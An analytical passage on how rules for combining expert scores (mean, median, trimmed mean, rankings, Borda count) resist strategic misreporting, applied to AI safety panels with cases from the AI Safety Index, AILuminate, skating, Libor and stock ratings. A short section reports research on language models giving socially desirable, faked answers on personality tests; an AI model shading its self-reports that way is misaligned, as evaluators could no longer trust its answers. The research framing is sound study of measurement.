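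Philippos Louis, Matías Núñez and Dimitrios Xefteris, among others, have compared the mean, trimmed mean and median in laboratory experiments. In such experiments, each participant is assigned a target and earns more the closer the group's result comes to it. People generally exaggerate more under the mean than under the median. But some stop short of the extreme under the mean, and some misreport even under the median, so explaining the rule to a panel probably matters as well as choosing it. Unlike these participants, safety evaluators could damage their professional reputations by giving an absurd score, which may make them exaggerate less, or at least more plausibly.

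### Verbal grades and majority judgment

The median also works with grades that can be ranked but have no numerical distances between them. Balinski and Laraki based a voting method, majority judgment, on this. Each judge gives each candidate a grade from a shared scale, such as Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good and Excellent. The candidate's final grade is the median, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of judges is even. To rank candidates with equal final grades, the organiser removes one copy of that grade from each candidate and compares the new middle grades, repeating this until they differ.

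Majority judgment is strategyproof in the grade for a judge who wants the final grade to match their own, but it is only partly strategyproof in the ranking. Suppose model X has a final grade of Good and model Y has Very Good, but one judge sincerely grades X above Y and wants X ranked first. They can raise X's final grade only if they gave X Good or lower, because raising a grade that is already above the median doesn't change the median. Similarly, they can lower Y's final grade only if they gave Y Very Good or higher. A judge who graded X above Y can't meet both conditions, so they can change at most one of the two final grades.

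One evaluator may be enough to change which model ranks first. Suppose the evaluator gave X Excellent and Y Very Good, while the other four gave Y two Fairs, a Very Good and an Excellent. By changing Y's grade to Poor, the evaluator lowers Y's final grade to Fair and puts X first. A developer on a panel that compares its own model with a competitor's would have a reason to do this. Median grading therefore protects better against misreporting when a panel decides whether each model is good enough than when it ranks them.

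### How many grades to offer

Under the mean, the number of grades makes little difference to evaluators who exaggerate as much as they can. The equilibrium reports in the running example are all 0 or 10, so the evaluators would behave the same way if the scale offered only 0, 5 and 10. Under the median, sincere evaluators can use every grade, so a shorter scale reduces precision. If a single grade covers everything from 5 to 7, the company can't tell whether the model is above or below 6.5.

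When managers read a report and decide for themselves, as they often do at AI companies, a fine scale may offer more precision than an expert with a stake in the decision can credibly provide. In a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, an expert who knows the truth sends a message that nobody can check, with no penalty for lying. The decision-maker then does whatever seems best in light of it. If the expert always wants a somewhat higher result than the decision-maker does, the expert would inflate exact messages, so they aren't credible. The expert can credibly report only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

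Suppose every true score from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and a staff evaluator always wants the company to act on a score one point above the truth. Suppose also that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the score the company acts on and the score that side wants. Then at most two messages are credible, "below 3" and "above 3". The company acts on 1.5 after the first and 6.5 after the second, the average scores in the two ranges. An evaluator who knows the true score is exactly 3 wants 4, which is 2.5 points from either response, so they don't mind which message they send. If the true score is lower, they prefer to send "below 3", and if it is higher, they prefer "above 3".

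With these assumptions, the number of credible messages N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 10, where b is the evaluator's bias in points. A bias of half a point allows three messages, but a bias of 2.5 points or more allows only one, so the company learns nothing from the report. If an evaluator with a one-point bias writes "7.3", the company can infer only that the true score is probably above 3.

These numbers apply to one expert whose claims nobody can check. An auditor who attaches test logs, or who expects another team to repeat the tests, can credibly say much more. So asking staff for checkable evidence is more useful than giving them a scale with more decimal places.

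### What the median leaves out

The strongest argument against the median is that it discards information. A's false 0 doesn't change it, but neither would a sincere 0. Suppose four evaluators find nothing alarming and report 8. The fifth, the only one able to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, finds that it helps a great deal and reports 0. The company would hold the model back if it used the mean, 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4, but would release it if it used the median, 8.

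The proof of strategyproofness is still valid in such a case, but it assumes that each evaluator knows which result they want, and that assumption no longer fits. The four who reported 8 would want a much lower score if they knew what the fifth had found. In 2015, Frank Rosar compared the mean and the median for committees of this kind, whose members hold different evidence that bears on what they all want. He found conditions under which the mean does better, even though members report strategically.

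The median loses some information even when everyone has seen similar evidence. If five sincere evaluators make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45 points and that of their median 0.54. The median of five scores is therefore about as precise as the mean of 3.5. This loss is small by comparison if the company expects exaggeration, because A's false 0 alone moves the mean by a full point. The median is a poor choice for a panel of disinterested specialists who each tested something different.

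A company can get some of the benefits of both rules by collecting independent scores, having the evaluators show one another their evidence, and then taking the median of a second set of scores. The biology specialist could then persuade the others to lower their scores from 8. But the discussion can also put social pressure on evaluators, so the company should keep both sets of scores and ask evaluators to explain any changes.

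Another way to keep the specialist's finding visible is to score each hazard separately. The panel can then take the median for biology, the median for cyberattacks and so on, which theorists call the coordinate-wise median. Jia judges such rules by how the total distance between the result and what the participants want compares with the smallest total possible. For three or more participants and any number of dimensions, the coordinate-wise median has the best worst case among strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike. Its total distance is never more than about 55% above the minimum. The result assumes that people care equally about a point of error on any dimension. This isn't true of an evaluator who cares far more about biological weapons than about rude answers, though separate medians still seem a sensible starting point. Li and colleagues find that under separate means, strategic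 participants exaggerate on each dimension just as they would on a single one.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a prominent case of experts grading safety on several dimensions, uses means throughout. For the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers gave nine companies letter grades against absolute standards in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. An A+ was worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores to get each company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

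If all seven reviewers grade an area, a reviewer who changes a company's grade from C to F lowers its score in that area by 2.0 ÷ 7 = 0.29 and its overall score by a sixth of that, about 0.05. The largest possible change, from A+ to F, lowers the area score by 0.61 and the overall score by 0.10. If the reviewer makes that change in all six areas, the overall score falls by 0.61. But reviewers grade only the areas that match their expertise, so an area may have fewer than seven. With three reviewers, a change from A+ to F would lower the area score by 1.43 and the overall score by 0.24.

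Some of the published differences are smaller than a twentieth of a point. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. With seven reviewers in each area, one reviewer could have put Alibaba Cloud ahead by giving Z.ai an F instead of a D in a single area. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, with a score 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One reviewer could have kept it at C+ by giving it a B+ instead of a C in one area. But to swap the top two companies, one reviewer would have had to lower Anthropic's grade by about 1.4 points in every area and raise OpenAI's by as much.

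There is no evidence that any reviewer exaggerated. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and let them explain their grades in writing, which makes an absurd grade harder to defend. But it doesn't set fixed weights for the 37 indicators, so two honest reviewers can reach quite different grades from the same evidence, and a strategic reviewer would be hard to tell from an honest one. It also keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure but prevents outsiders from checking whether a company's score depends on one unusual grade. The institute could publish the spread of grades without names and report the median next to the mean.

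Neither step would help with misreporting by the companies. The institute says it can't independently verify their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered its latest survey. If a company misdescribes its safety tests and all the reviewers believe it, its grade will be too high under any aggregation rule.

### AILuminate

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the AILuminate benchmark, which sends a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. Several AI models, rather than a human panel, judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and a procedure combines their judgements. The score is the percentage of answers judged to break the rules.

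The grade mostly depends on how that percentage compares with a reference system's. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, grades a chatbot Poor if it has more than 3 times as many violations as the reference system, Fair for 1.5 to 3 times, Good for 0.5 to 1.5 times, and Very Good for less than 0.5 times. Excellent requires a violation rate below 0.1%, whatever the reference system's rate.

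A developer's grade can therefore fall even if its product doesn't change. A chatbot with 2.8% violations gets Good when the reference has 2%, because it has 1.4 times as many, but it drops to Fair if the reference improves to 1%, because it then has 2.8 times as many. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and raise the standard over time. In principle, a developer whose small open model helps set the reference could also make its other products look better by letting that model get worse.

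The definition of the reference limits this trick. The benchmark takes the two best-scoring systems among relatively open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If one of them falls below the third-best system, that system takes its place, so a developer that controls only one of them can't make the reference worse than the third-best score. The second-lowest report on a safety panel is stable for the same reason.

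The judges could still be biased. Ghosh and colleagues use several models because a single one might favour chatbots from its own developer. They keep the exact models and how they combine the judgements secret, so that developers can't build a filter that scores perfectly without being perfectly safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from working out how far one biased judge could move a grade. People help train some of the judges by labelling sample answers as violations or not. Three raters label each answer, and a simple majority decides.

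The judging models also make honest mistakes, and the benchmark's designers would rather have them flag a safe answer than miss a dangerous one. The reference system produces the same false alarms, which offsets much of their effect on the grades. Even so, the margin of error for one chatbot can span several grades, and it widens as violations increase. This is a problem because the grade is supposed to help non-specialists decide whether to release a system. The grade also describes ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models got Good or Very Good, but that every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its safeguards.

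## What happened when skating judges, banks and stock analysts reported scores

Outsiders can't check whether the AI Safety Index's reviewers exaggerate, but skating judges, banks and stock analysts have left better records. Outsiders could see, or later discovered, that a false report could bring a judge's compatriot a medal, a bank a trading profit, or an analyst's employer business.

### Skating judges

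At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five of the nine judges in the pairs event placed a Russian pair first and four preferred a Canadian pair. The French judge said her national federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians, though she later retracted this, and the Canadians also received gold medals. Judges' marks then served only to rank the skaters, so a majority of five could decide a close contest however strongly the other four disagreed.

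*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the scores judges gave athletes from their own country with the scores the rest of the panel gave the same athletes. Judges in both figure skating and ski jumping favoured their own country. The size of the bias varied with the stakes, how closely the judges were watched, and how subjective the judgement was. This suggests that the bias was strategic, because judges who simply preferred their own country's style would have little reason to prefer it less under scrutiny.

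Ski jumping judges compensated for a colleague's national bias, whereas figure skating judges seemed to trade votes and score in blocs. Career incentives may explain part of this difference. A central body chose the Olympic ski jumping judges and was less likely to pick biased ones, whereas national federations chose the figure skating judges and were more likely to pick biased ones. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) held up ski jumping as the better model. However, the University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) puts the bias in ski jumping at 0.3 style points or more, and estimates that it can change almost 20% of final rankings.

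Zitzewitz also concluded that both sports, and skating in particular, discounted extreme scores too heavily. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports his argument that an organisation loses important information when it discards outlying opinions. In skating, discounting extreme scores may also have encouraged vote trading, because a bloc that controlled the middle of the panel didn't have to worry about how low the other judges' scores were.

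After the scandal, the International Skating Union replaced the ranks with points for each jump, spin and other element. For each element it dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest. It also hid which judge had given which mark. This was meant to deter people from buying votes, since a judge couldn't prove how they had voted, but it also stopped journalists and researchers from checking individual judges.

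Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, got around the judges' anonymity by comparing skaters' results when a compatriot was on the panel with their results when none was. The difference includes the compatriot's own favouritism and any votes the compatriot obtained from other judges. It grew slightly after the reform, so the changes as a whole didn't reduce bias. The study can't show what anonymity did by itself, because the points system and trimming were introduced at the same time. Trimming also didn't treat outliers more strictly than before, because the old majority rule already ignored how extreme a judge's marks were.

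The union ended judges' anonymity before the 2016–17 season. *home country preference analysis* (2018) used the newly public marks from major competitions up to December 2017. It calculated the total each skater would have received from each judge's marks alone, subtracted the average of the other judges' totals, and adjusted for how generous each judge usually was. It then compared 1,305 totals for judges' compatriots with 13,375 for other skaters. After these adjustments, judges scored compatriots 3.4 points higher than other skaters. The gap ranged from 2.2 points in the women's short programme to 4.8 in the free dance. At one event in 2016, for example, the judge from Kazakhstan gave the Kazakh skater Denis Ten 185.88 for his free skate, while the other eight judges averaged 178.71.

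So naming the judges didn't end favouritism, though the 3.4 points can't show whether favouritism was better or worse under anonymity. Their effect on a result is smaller than it looks. With nine judges and the highest and lowest marks dropped, a judge who adds 3.4 points raises the final score by at most 3.4 ÷ 7, or 0.49. That can still matter, since only 0.20 points separated third and fourth in the free dance at the 2017 Grand Prix Final. (Both couples were American, so national bias is an unlikely explanation for that particular order.)

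Freeski halfpipe provides a cleaner test of trimming. Skiers do tricks on the walls of a long channel of snow, and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the organisers averaged all five judges' scores. Then they moved to six judges, occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The judges' names were public throughout. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analysed 29,383 scores from before and after the change.

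Before it, judges gave compatriots on average 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's competitions and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards, the gap was −0.10 in men's competitions and 0.21 in women's. The bias was no longer statistically significant in most analyses that controlled for differences between judges and between runs.

Arithmetic alone doesn't explain the fall. On the old panel of five, a judge who added half a point raised the result by 0.1. On a panel of six with two scores dropped, the same half point raises it by 0.125 if the judge's score stays among the four that count. A judge who goes above everyone else can still help a compatriot, because that judge's score is dropped and the next-highest, which would otherwise have been dropped, counts instead. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges may score honestly to protect their reputations. Dropped scores are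 crossed out in the official results, so everyone can see whose they were.

The panels also grew, and a year or so later an automatic alert began to flag large gaps between scores. Scores for the same run did not become less spread out, as they would have if judges had simply moved closer together to avoid the alert. The skating and skiing results are at least consistent with the idea that trimming restrains judges more when outsiders can see whose scores the rule dropped.

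An AI safety panel could use the same method, because comparing evaluators with their colleagues doesn't require anyone to know how dangerous a model really is. The method would miss a bias that the whole panel shared, such as fear of annoying the industry. It also needs a lot of data, and seven reviewers who each grade nine companies in six areas produce at most 378 grades, compared with more than 200,000 marks in the skating data. Skating results also list each judge's nationality, but a safety panel's results wouldn't show which evaluators hope to work for a developer.

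These differences are a reason to publish individual grades with each reviewer's declared ties and a name or, failing that, a code that stays the same across editions. A code protects reviewers less than full secrecy does, since colleagues on a panel of seven may guess whose it is, but it would let outsiders look for patterns over several years. When evaluators face retaliation, secrecy may still be the better choice, though someone independent of the developers should then hold the named scores and check them.

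### Banks and Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the interest rate that set payments on loans and derivatives around the world. Each morning, every bank on a panel submitted the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. The organisers dropped roughly the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. For the US dollar panel of 18 banks, they dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other ten.

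The banks had two motives to misreport. Their traders held positions that gained or lost money when the rate moved, and during the financial crisis a high submission could suggest that others were afraid to lend to the bank. In 2012 the US derivatives regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reports going back to 2005, and UBS settled for $1.5 billion later that year. Messages between traders and the staff who submitted rates, released as part of the Barclays settlement, showed manipulation on particular days.

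Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) explain in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* that one bank can move a trimmed mean even when the rule discards its submission. They call the opposite belief a common misconception. On 29 June 2012 the seven banks on the Australian dollar panel submitted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03%. The rule dropped 3.90 and 4.03, and the other five averaged 4.004%. If the lowest bank had submitted 4.03 instead, the rule would have dropped 3.99 and one 4.03, and the average would have been 4.012%, which is 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher.

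Small changes like this were worth a lot of money. Deutsche Bank calculated in September 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million for each basis-point change in Libor or Euribor, the equivalent rate for euros.

To see how far banks could have moved the rates under different rules, Eisl and colleagues took the actual submissions for 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012. For each day they replaced the lowest submission with a copy of the highest and recalculated the rate. Then they did the same with the two and the three lowest, to imitate collusion. The average changes for one bank and for three, in basis points, were:

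| Panel | Banks misreporting | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euribor, 37 or more banks | 1 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Euribor, 37 or more banks | 3 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| US dollar Libor, 16 to 18 banks | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| US dollar Libor, 16 to 18 banks | 3 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Australian dollar Libor, 7 or 8 banks | 1 | 1.46 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Australian dollar Libor, 7 or 8 banks | 3 | 3.28 | 3.47 | 3.82 |

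The median resisted manipulation best in every case except the last, three false reports on a panel of seven or eight, where it did worst. With so few honest reports left, the median can move a long way. Eisl and colleagues conclude that no rule can make up for collusion on a very small panel, and that the remedy is a larger panel. They also tested trimming the submissions and then picking one of the remaining numbers at random. Manipulation moved the rate about as much on average as it did under the trimmed mean, but the outcome of any one attempt was less predictable. In the published version of the study, *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (2017), Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam again conclude that other rules could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation.

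The figures show what banks could have done if the other submissions had stayed the same. Krumer and colleagues point out that Libor always used trimming during the period, so nobody knows how the banks would have behaved without it. They might have exaggerated more under the mean, as the theory of the mean and median predicts. The calculation also doesn't measure how often banks colluded. University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports research showing that whole groups of major banks could have taken part in a cartel, and that the rates remained vulnerable to collusion even after the reforms.

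Libor manipulation was hard to prove, even with years of published submissions. Only the middle group of submissions counted, and a typical bank on the two Libor panels was in that group on about half the days. It often switched between being too high and too low to count from one day to the next. Honest differences in banks' credit and need for cash could produce the same pattern as cheating. Eisl and colleagues thought it almost impossible to prove manipulation by a particular bank from its submissions alone, and investigators relied on emails and telephone calls.

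The question could also have several defensible answers, because a bank that hadn't borrowed that morning had to estimate what it would have paid. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two former traders, one over Libor and the other over Euribor. It held that the juries should have decided whether a submission influenced by trading interests was still an honest answer. An AI evaluator who could honestly defend either a 6 or a 7, and picked whichever helped a client, would be at least as hard to convict.

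Publishing the banks' names alongside their submissions had a drawback that naming skating judges doesn't, because each submission described the bank's own health rather than somebody else's performance. A British government review in 2012 therefore recommended waiting three months before publishing each bank's figures. Regulators eventually moved the market to rates calculated from actual transactions, and the dollar Libor panel stopped in June 2023. That reform changed both the data reported and the way it is combined, so the end of Libor isn't evidence for or against the trimmed mean.

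AI safety panels are usually no larger than the smallest Libor panels. In the running example, suppose A, who believes 5, copies E's 9. The reports become 9, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean rises from 7 to 7.8, but the median and the trimmed mean both rise to 8. In the table for a single bank, the median did better than the mean because most submissions were close together in the middle. The five evaluators' beliefs are spread evenly, so the median loses that advantage here. If B also reports 9, the mean is 8.4 and the median is 9. A company that fears captured evaluators should therefore enlarge the panel, or screen it carefully, before relying heavily on the median.

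Most judgements about a model also have no equivalent of a loan transaction to check them against, though test logs come closest. Evaluators report on a model perhaps once or twice, whereas the banks reported every morning, so a statistical search for suspicious reports would have even less data than it did there. Companies should keep the drafts and the correspondence between evaluators and developers, since the equivalent records decided the Libor cases.

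### Stock analysts

Analysts at investment banks publish ratings of companies' shares, traditionally on a five-grade scale from "strong buy" to "sell". The banks also earn fees from those companies for selling new shares and arranging mergers, so a harsh rating could lose the bank a client. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged internet companies that they were recommending to the public, calling one a "piece of junk". Such direct evidence of what the reporter believed is rare in cases of strategic misreporting.

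American rules approved in May 2002 addressed the problem partly by changing the reporting format. From that September, every research report had to state what percentage of the firm's ratings amounted to "buy", "hold" and "sell". A firm with more grades had to sort them into those three categories. It also had to state what share of the companies in each category had been its investment banking clients in the past year. In a settlement completed in April 2003, ten large firms paid about $1.4 billion and agreed to separate their research from their investment banking. Many firms moved to three grades around this time.

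Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy, Maureen McNichols and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, found that the share of "buy" ratings fell from 74% in mid-2000 to 42% in June 2003, while the share of "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. The decline in "buy" ratings began two years before the disclosure rule, and share prices had collapsed in the meantime, which gave analysts good reasons to become gloomier. Barber and colleagues still concluded that the rule was probably responsible for at least part of the decline.

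Moving to three grades can also change the figures without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a firm rates 100 companies and gives 30 a "strong buy", 30 a "buy", 35 a "hold" and 5 a "sell". Under the disclosure rule, it reports 60% buys. If it then adopts three grades, so that "strong buy" becomes "buy" and the old "buy" becomes "hold", it reports 30% buys.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts whose employers had business ties to a company with analysts whose employers had none. After the reforms, ties no longer made an optimistic rating more likely, but analysts with ties were still reluctant to give a pessimistic one. This comparison is better evidence that the reforms reduced misreporting than the fall in "buy" ratings is, because both groups worked in the same falling market. It can't separate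 the effect of publishing rating distributions from the effect of the new limits on how banks could pay and direct their analysts.

To estimate how much investors learned from a new rating, Kadan and colleagues also measured how much the share price moved when an analyst issued it. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative, probably in part because "hold" now covered a wider range of opinions, from mildly positive to mildly negative. A safety panel that cut its scale to three grades might lose information in the same way.

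Publishing the distribution of a firm's ratings helps readers even if it doesn't change what analysts write. Barber and colleagues found that shares upgraded to "buy" did better afterwards if the firm upgrading them had few "buy" ratings than if it rated almost everything "buy". An AI evaluator could likewise publish how many models it has found acceptable, separately for developers that pay it or give it access and for developers that don't. Without this split, an evaluator could look strict by failing obscure models from companies it has no dealings with.

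A large brokerage rates hundreds of companies, while an AI evaluator may assess only a handful of models a year. An evaluator that approves all four models it tests may be lenient, or all four may be safe. Investors can also check an analyst's "buy" rating against the share price within months. Safety judgements can rarely be checked this way, because a model may cause no disaster because it was safe, because it was well guarded, or by luck. And if readers treat every high approval rate as a sign that developers have captured the evaluator, even an honest evaluator has a reason to fail a safe model occasionally.

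## Rankings and forced comparisons

If investors had asked analysts to rank companies instead of rating them, no analyst could have recommended nearly all of them, because half would have been in the bottom half. Similarly, an AI evaluator who depends on several developers for access and would like to call all their models safe has to rank one model last if ties aren't allowed.

Rankings also remove differences in how people use a scale. Suppose three evaluators score models X and Y for safety. All three give X an 8, but evaluator A gives Y a 3 and the other two give it a 9. X has the higher mean, 8 against 7, although two of the three think Y is safer. A has more influence than the others because A's scores are further apart. If they rank the models instead, each evaluator has the same influence and Y comes first. But A may have given Y a 3 because of a serious finding, and a ranking doesn't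 show how serious it was.

A ranking also cannot show whether even the top model is safe. An evaluator who thinks three models deserve 9, 8 and 7 out of 10 submits the same ranking as one who thinks they deserve 3, 2 and 1. A regulator could still use a ranking to decide which model to inspect first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs more information. It could ask evaluators to mark the point in their ranking below which no model is acceptable, although they would then also be voting yes or no on every model.

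### Forced choices in personality tests

Psychologists have compared ratings with forced comparisons because job applicants have a motive to describe themselves favourably. On a rating questionnaire, an applicant can strongly agree that they are friendly, diligent and sociable. On a forced-choice questionnaire, the applicant has to choose which of the three describes them best and which least, so they can't claim all three equally.

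*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice scores when little depended on the result with scores when a job was at stake or participants had to imagine that one was. Higher stakes raised scores by only 0.06 standard deviations on average. Ratings seem much easier to inflate. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Scott Birkeland and colleagues, job applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. The two meta-analyses drew on different studies, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the format's effect.

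Inflation also varied around the average of 0.06, and *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* reports more of it on traits that were highly relevant to the job. Applicants can still fake when they can tell which answer the employer wants, as when someone applying to be an accountant has to choose between "careful with figures" and "enjoys parties". Test designers therefore try to pair statements that sound equally desirable, and *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* attributes substantially better resistance to faking only to properly designed forced-choice tests.

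Language models also describe themselves favourably on rating questionnaires. According to *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, or 1.10 standard deviations by human norms, as researchers put more of the questions into one prompt. Several models could identify a personality test from as few as five questions.

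*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested whether forced choice reduces this tendency. Nine language models answered as 50 invented people with known trait levels. The models rated 60 statements one at a time, and also compared the same statements in 30 pairs, indicating on a seven-point scale which statement in each pair was more accurate. Two other models had rated how desirable each statement was from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. The nine models answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

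With single ratings, the second instruction consistently produced large shifts towards desirable answers. The matched pairs reduced these shifts substantially, and the scores still largely reflected the assigned personalities, though the balance between reducing the shifts and preserving the personalities varied by model. Because the researchers told the models to fake, the experiment measures how much faking each format allows, but it can't show how often models fake without being told to.

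Forced-choice tests have a problem similar to the one with the top-ranked model. If a test awards a point for each chosen statement, everyone gets the same total, so the scores show which of a person's traits are strongest but not whether the person has more of a trait than someone else. Okada and colleagues addressed this with a statistical model that infers trait levels from many comparisons, but a panel that ranks three models produces far too little data for that. Even with enough data, the method would only place models relative to one another, and the company would still have to find the threshold between safe and unsafe.

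The evidence from personality tests applies better to a lenient evaluator than to a captured one. Matched pairs work because applicants can't tell which answer will get them the job, whereas an evaluator who wants X to beat Y knows how to rank them. A panel could match faults in the same way, asking which of two equally serious ones better describes a model, such as leaking private data or following harmful instructions in rare languages. Even an evaluator determined to praise the model would then have to reveal something about its weaknesses.

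### Burying a competitor under the Borda count

The Borda count is a common way to combine rankings. With three models, each evaluator's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. Suppose that on a panel of five, three evaluators rank the models X, Y, Z from safest to least safe, and two rank them Y, X, Z.

| Points | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 8 | 7 | 0 |
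| The two who prefer Y put X last | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| The three who prefer X also put Y last | 6 | 4 | 5 |

X wins if everyone is sincere. But the two who prefer Y can make it win by moving X from second place to last, although they don't believe X is less safe than Z. If the other three respond by putting Y last, X wins again, and Z finishes only one point behind X even though all five consider Z the least safe.

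Z can even win if the evaluators' opinions are slightly different. Suppose two evaluators rank the models X, Y, Z, two rank them Y, X, Z, and the fifth ranks them Z, X, Y. Sincere rankings give X 7 points, Y 6 and Z 2. If each pair puts the other pair's favourite last, the panel ranks Z safest, with 6 points to 5 for X and 4 for Y, although four of its five members think Z is the least safe.

A single evaluator can sometimes change the winner without misreporting their first choice. *Voting Methods*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which five voters rank four candidates and the leader beats the runner-up by 10 points to 9. One voter whose favourite is the runner-up then moves the leader from second place to last. The leader drops to 8 points, and the voter's favourite wins because it still has 9.

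### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No reasonable way of counting the rankings rules out strategic misreporting, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s. Suppose a rule takes a complete ranking from each participant and always picks exactly one winner, without using chance. If at least three options can win and participants may submit any ranking, the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same participant's ranking always decides the winner.

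A dictatorship here is a rule under which one particular person's favourite always wins. Such a rule is strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else can affect the result, but it ignores the other evaluators' reports. The theorem requires at least three options that can win, so it doesn't apply when there are two serious models and a third that the rule never picks. It also doesn't cover a rule that may declare a tie, but the company still has to break the tie, and if it always does so in the same way, the theorem applies to the whole procedure.

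The proof is short for two evaluators, A and B, and three models, X, Y and Z. Assume that the rule is strategyproof and that any model can win. As with scores, B's menu is the set of models B can still make the winner after A submits a ranking.

1. The rule always picks B's favourite from the menu. Otherwise B could gain by submitting a different ranking.
2. A's favourite is always on the menu. Say it is X. Some pair of rankings makes X win, so if B submits the ranking from that pair, A is able to get X. Since the rule is strategyproof, A's honest ranking must then produce X too.
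3. The menu depends only on which model A puts first. Suppose A could put X first in two different rankings, and only one of them left Z on the menu. If B ranked Z first and X second, that ranking would give A Z and the other would give A X. An A who sincerely held the first ranking would gain by submitting the second. The same argument works for Y.
4. The menu never contains exactly two models. Suppose it contains X and Y when A puts X first. If A's true ranking is X, Z, Y and B's is Z, Y, X, then Y wins. If A put Z first instead, Z would be on the menu and B's favourite would win. A likes Z better than Y, so A would gain by lying.
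5. So for each model that A might put first, either that model wins regardless of B, or B can choose from all three. Suppose A decides the winner by putting X first but leaves the choice to B by putting Y first. If A's true ranking is Y, X, Z and B's favourite is Z, then Z wins. A could get X by putting it first, and would prefer that. The same person must therefore decide in every case, and that person is a dictator.

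The argument extends to more evaluators and more models. When a panel picks the safest of three or more models, any acceptable rule will sometimes let an evaluator get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. This includes evaluators who only want the model they consider safest to win.

The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise or whether people will notice them. In the first Borda example, the two evaluators had to know that the vote was close and that Y was X's only serious competitor. A company can make this harder to know by collecting the rankings secretly and at the same time. Theorists have also found voting rules under which finding a useful lie can take an impractical amount of computation in a large election. This offers little protection to a small panel ranking three models, because an evaluator can try all six possible rankings.

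Gibbard also proved a broader theorem that covers scores, approvals and any other format, so switching from rankings to scores is not enough to rule out strategic misreporting. The median of scores is strategyproof only when preferences are single-peaked. A company could draw an evaluator's name at random and choose that person's favourite, which is strategyproof because nobody gains by naming a different model. But one captured evaluator on a panel of five would decide the result one time in five.

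### When majority rule is enough

Single-peaked preferences also make a strategyproof rule possible for rankings. Suppose a company is choosing between three versions of a model, with light, medium and strict safeguards. Evaluators may favour any of the three, but their preferences are single-peaked only if nobody ranks the medium version last. If two evaluators favour strict safeguards, two favour light ones and one favours medium, the medium version beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2. With an odd number of evaluators and single-peaked preferences, one version always beats every other head-to-head, and choosing that version is strategyproof.

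Models from different companies rarely fall in such an order, because one may be worst at refusing questions about biology and another at resisting hackers. Majority rule can also produce a clear winner when evaluators agree in weaker ways, as in the first Borda example, where everyone agreed that Z wasn't the safest. X beats Y by 3 votes to 2 and Z by 5 to 0. The two evaluators who prefer Y can't stop X from winning by putting it last, because the other three put it first.

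In such cases, the company may also want a rule that treats evaluators alike and options alike, respects unanimous preferences, ignores third options when comparing two, and always produces a winner. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin show that whenever preferences are restricted enough for some strategyproof rule to have all these properties, majority rule is the only one that does.

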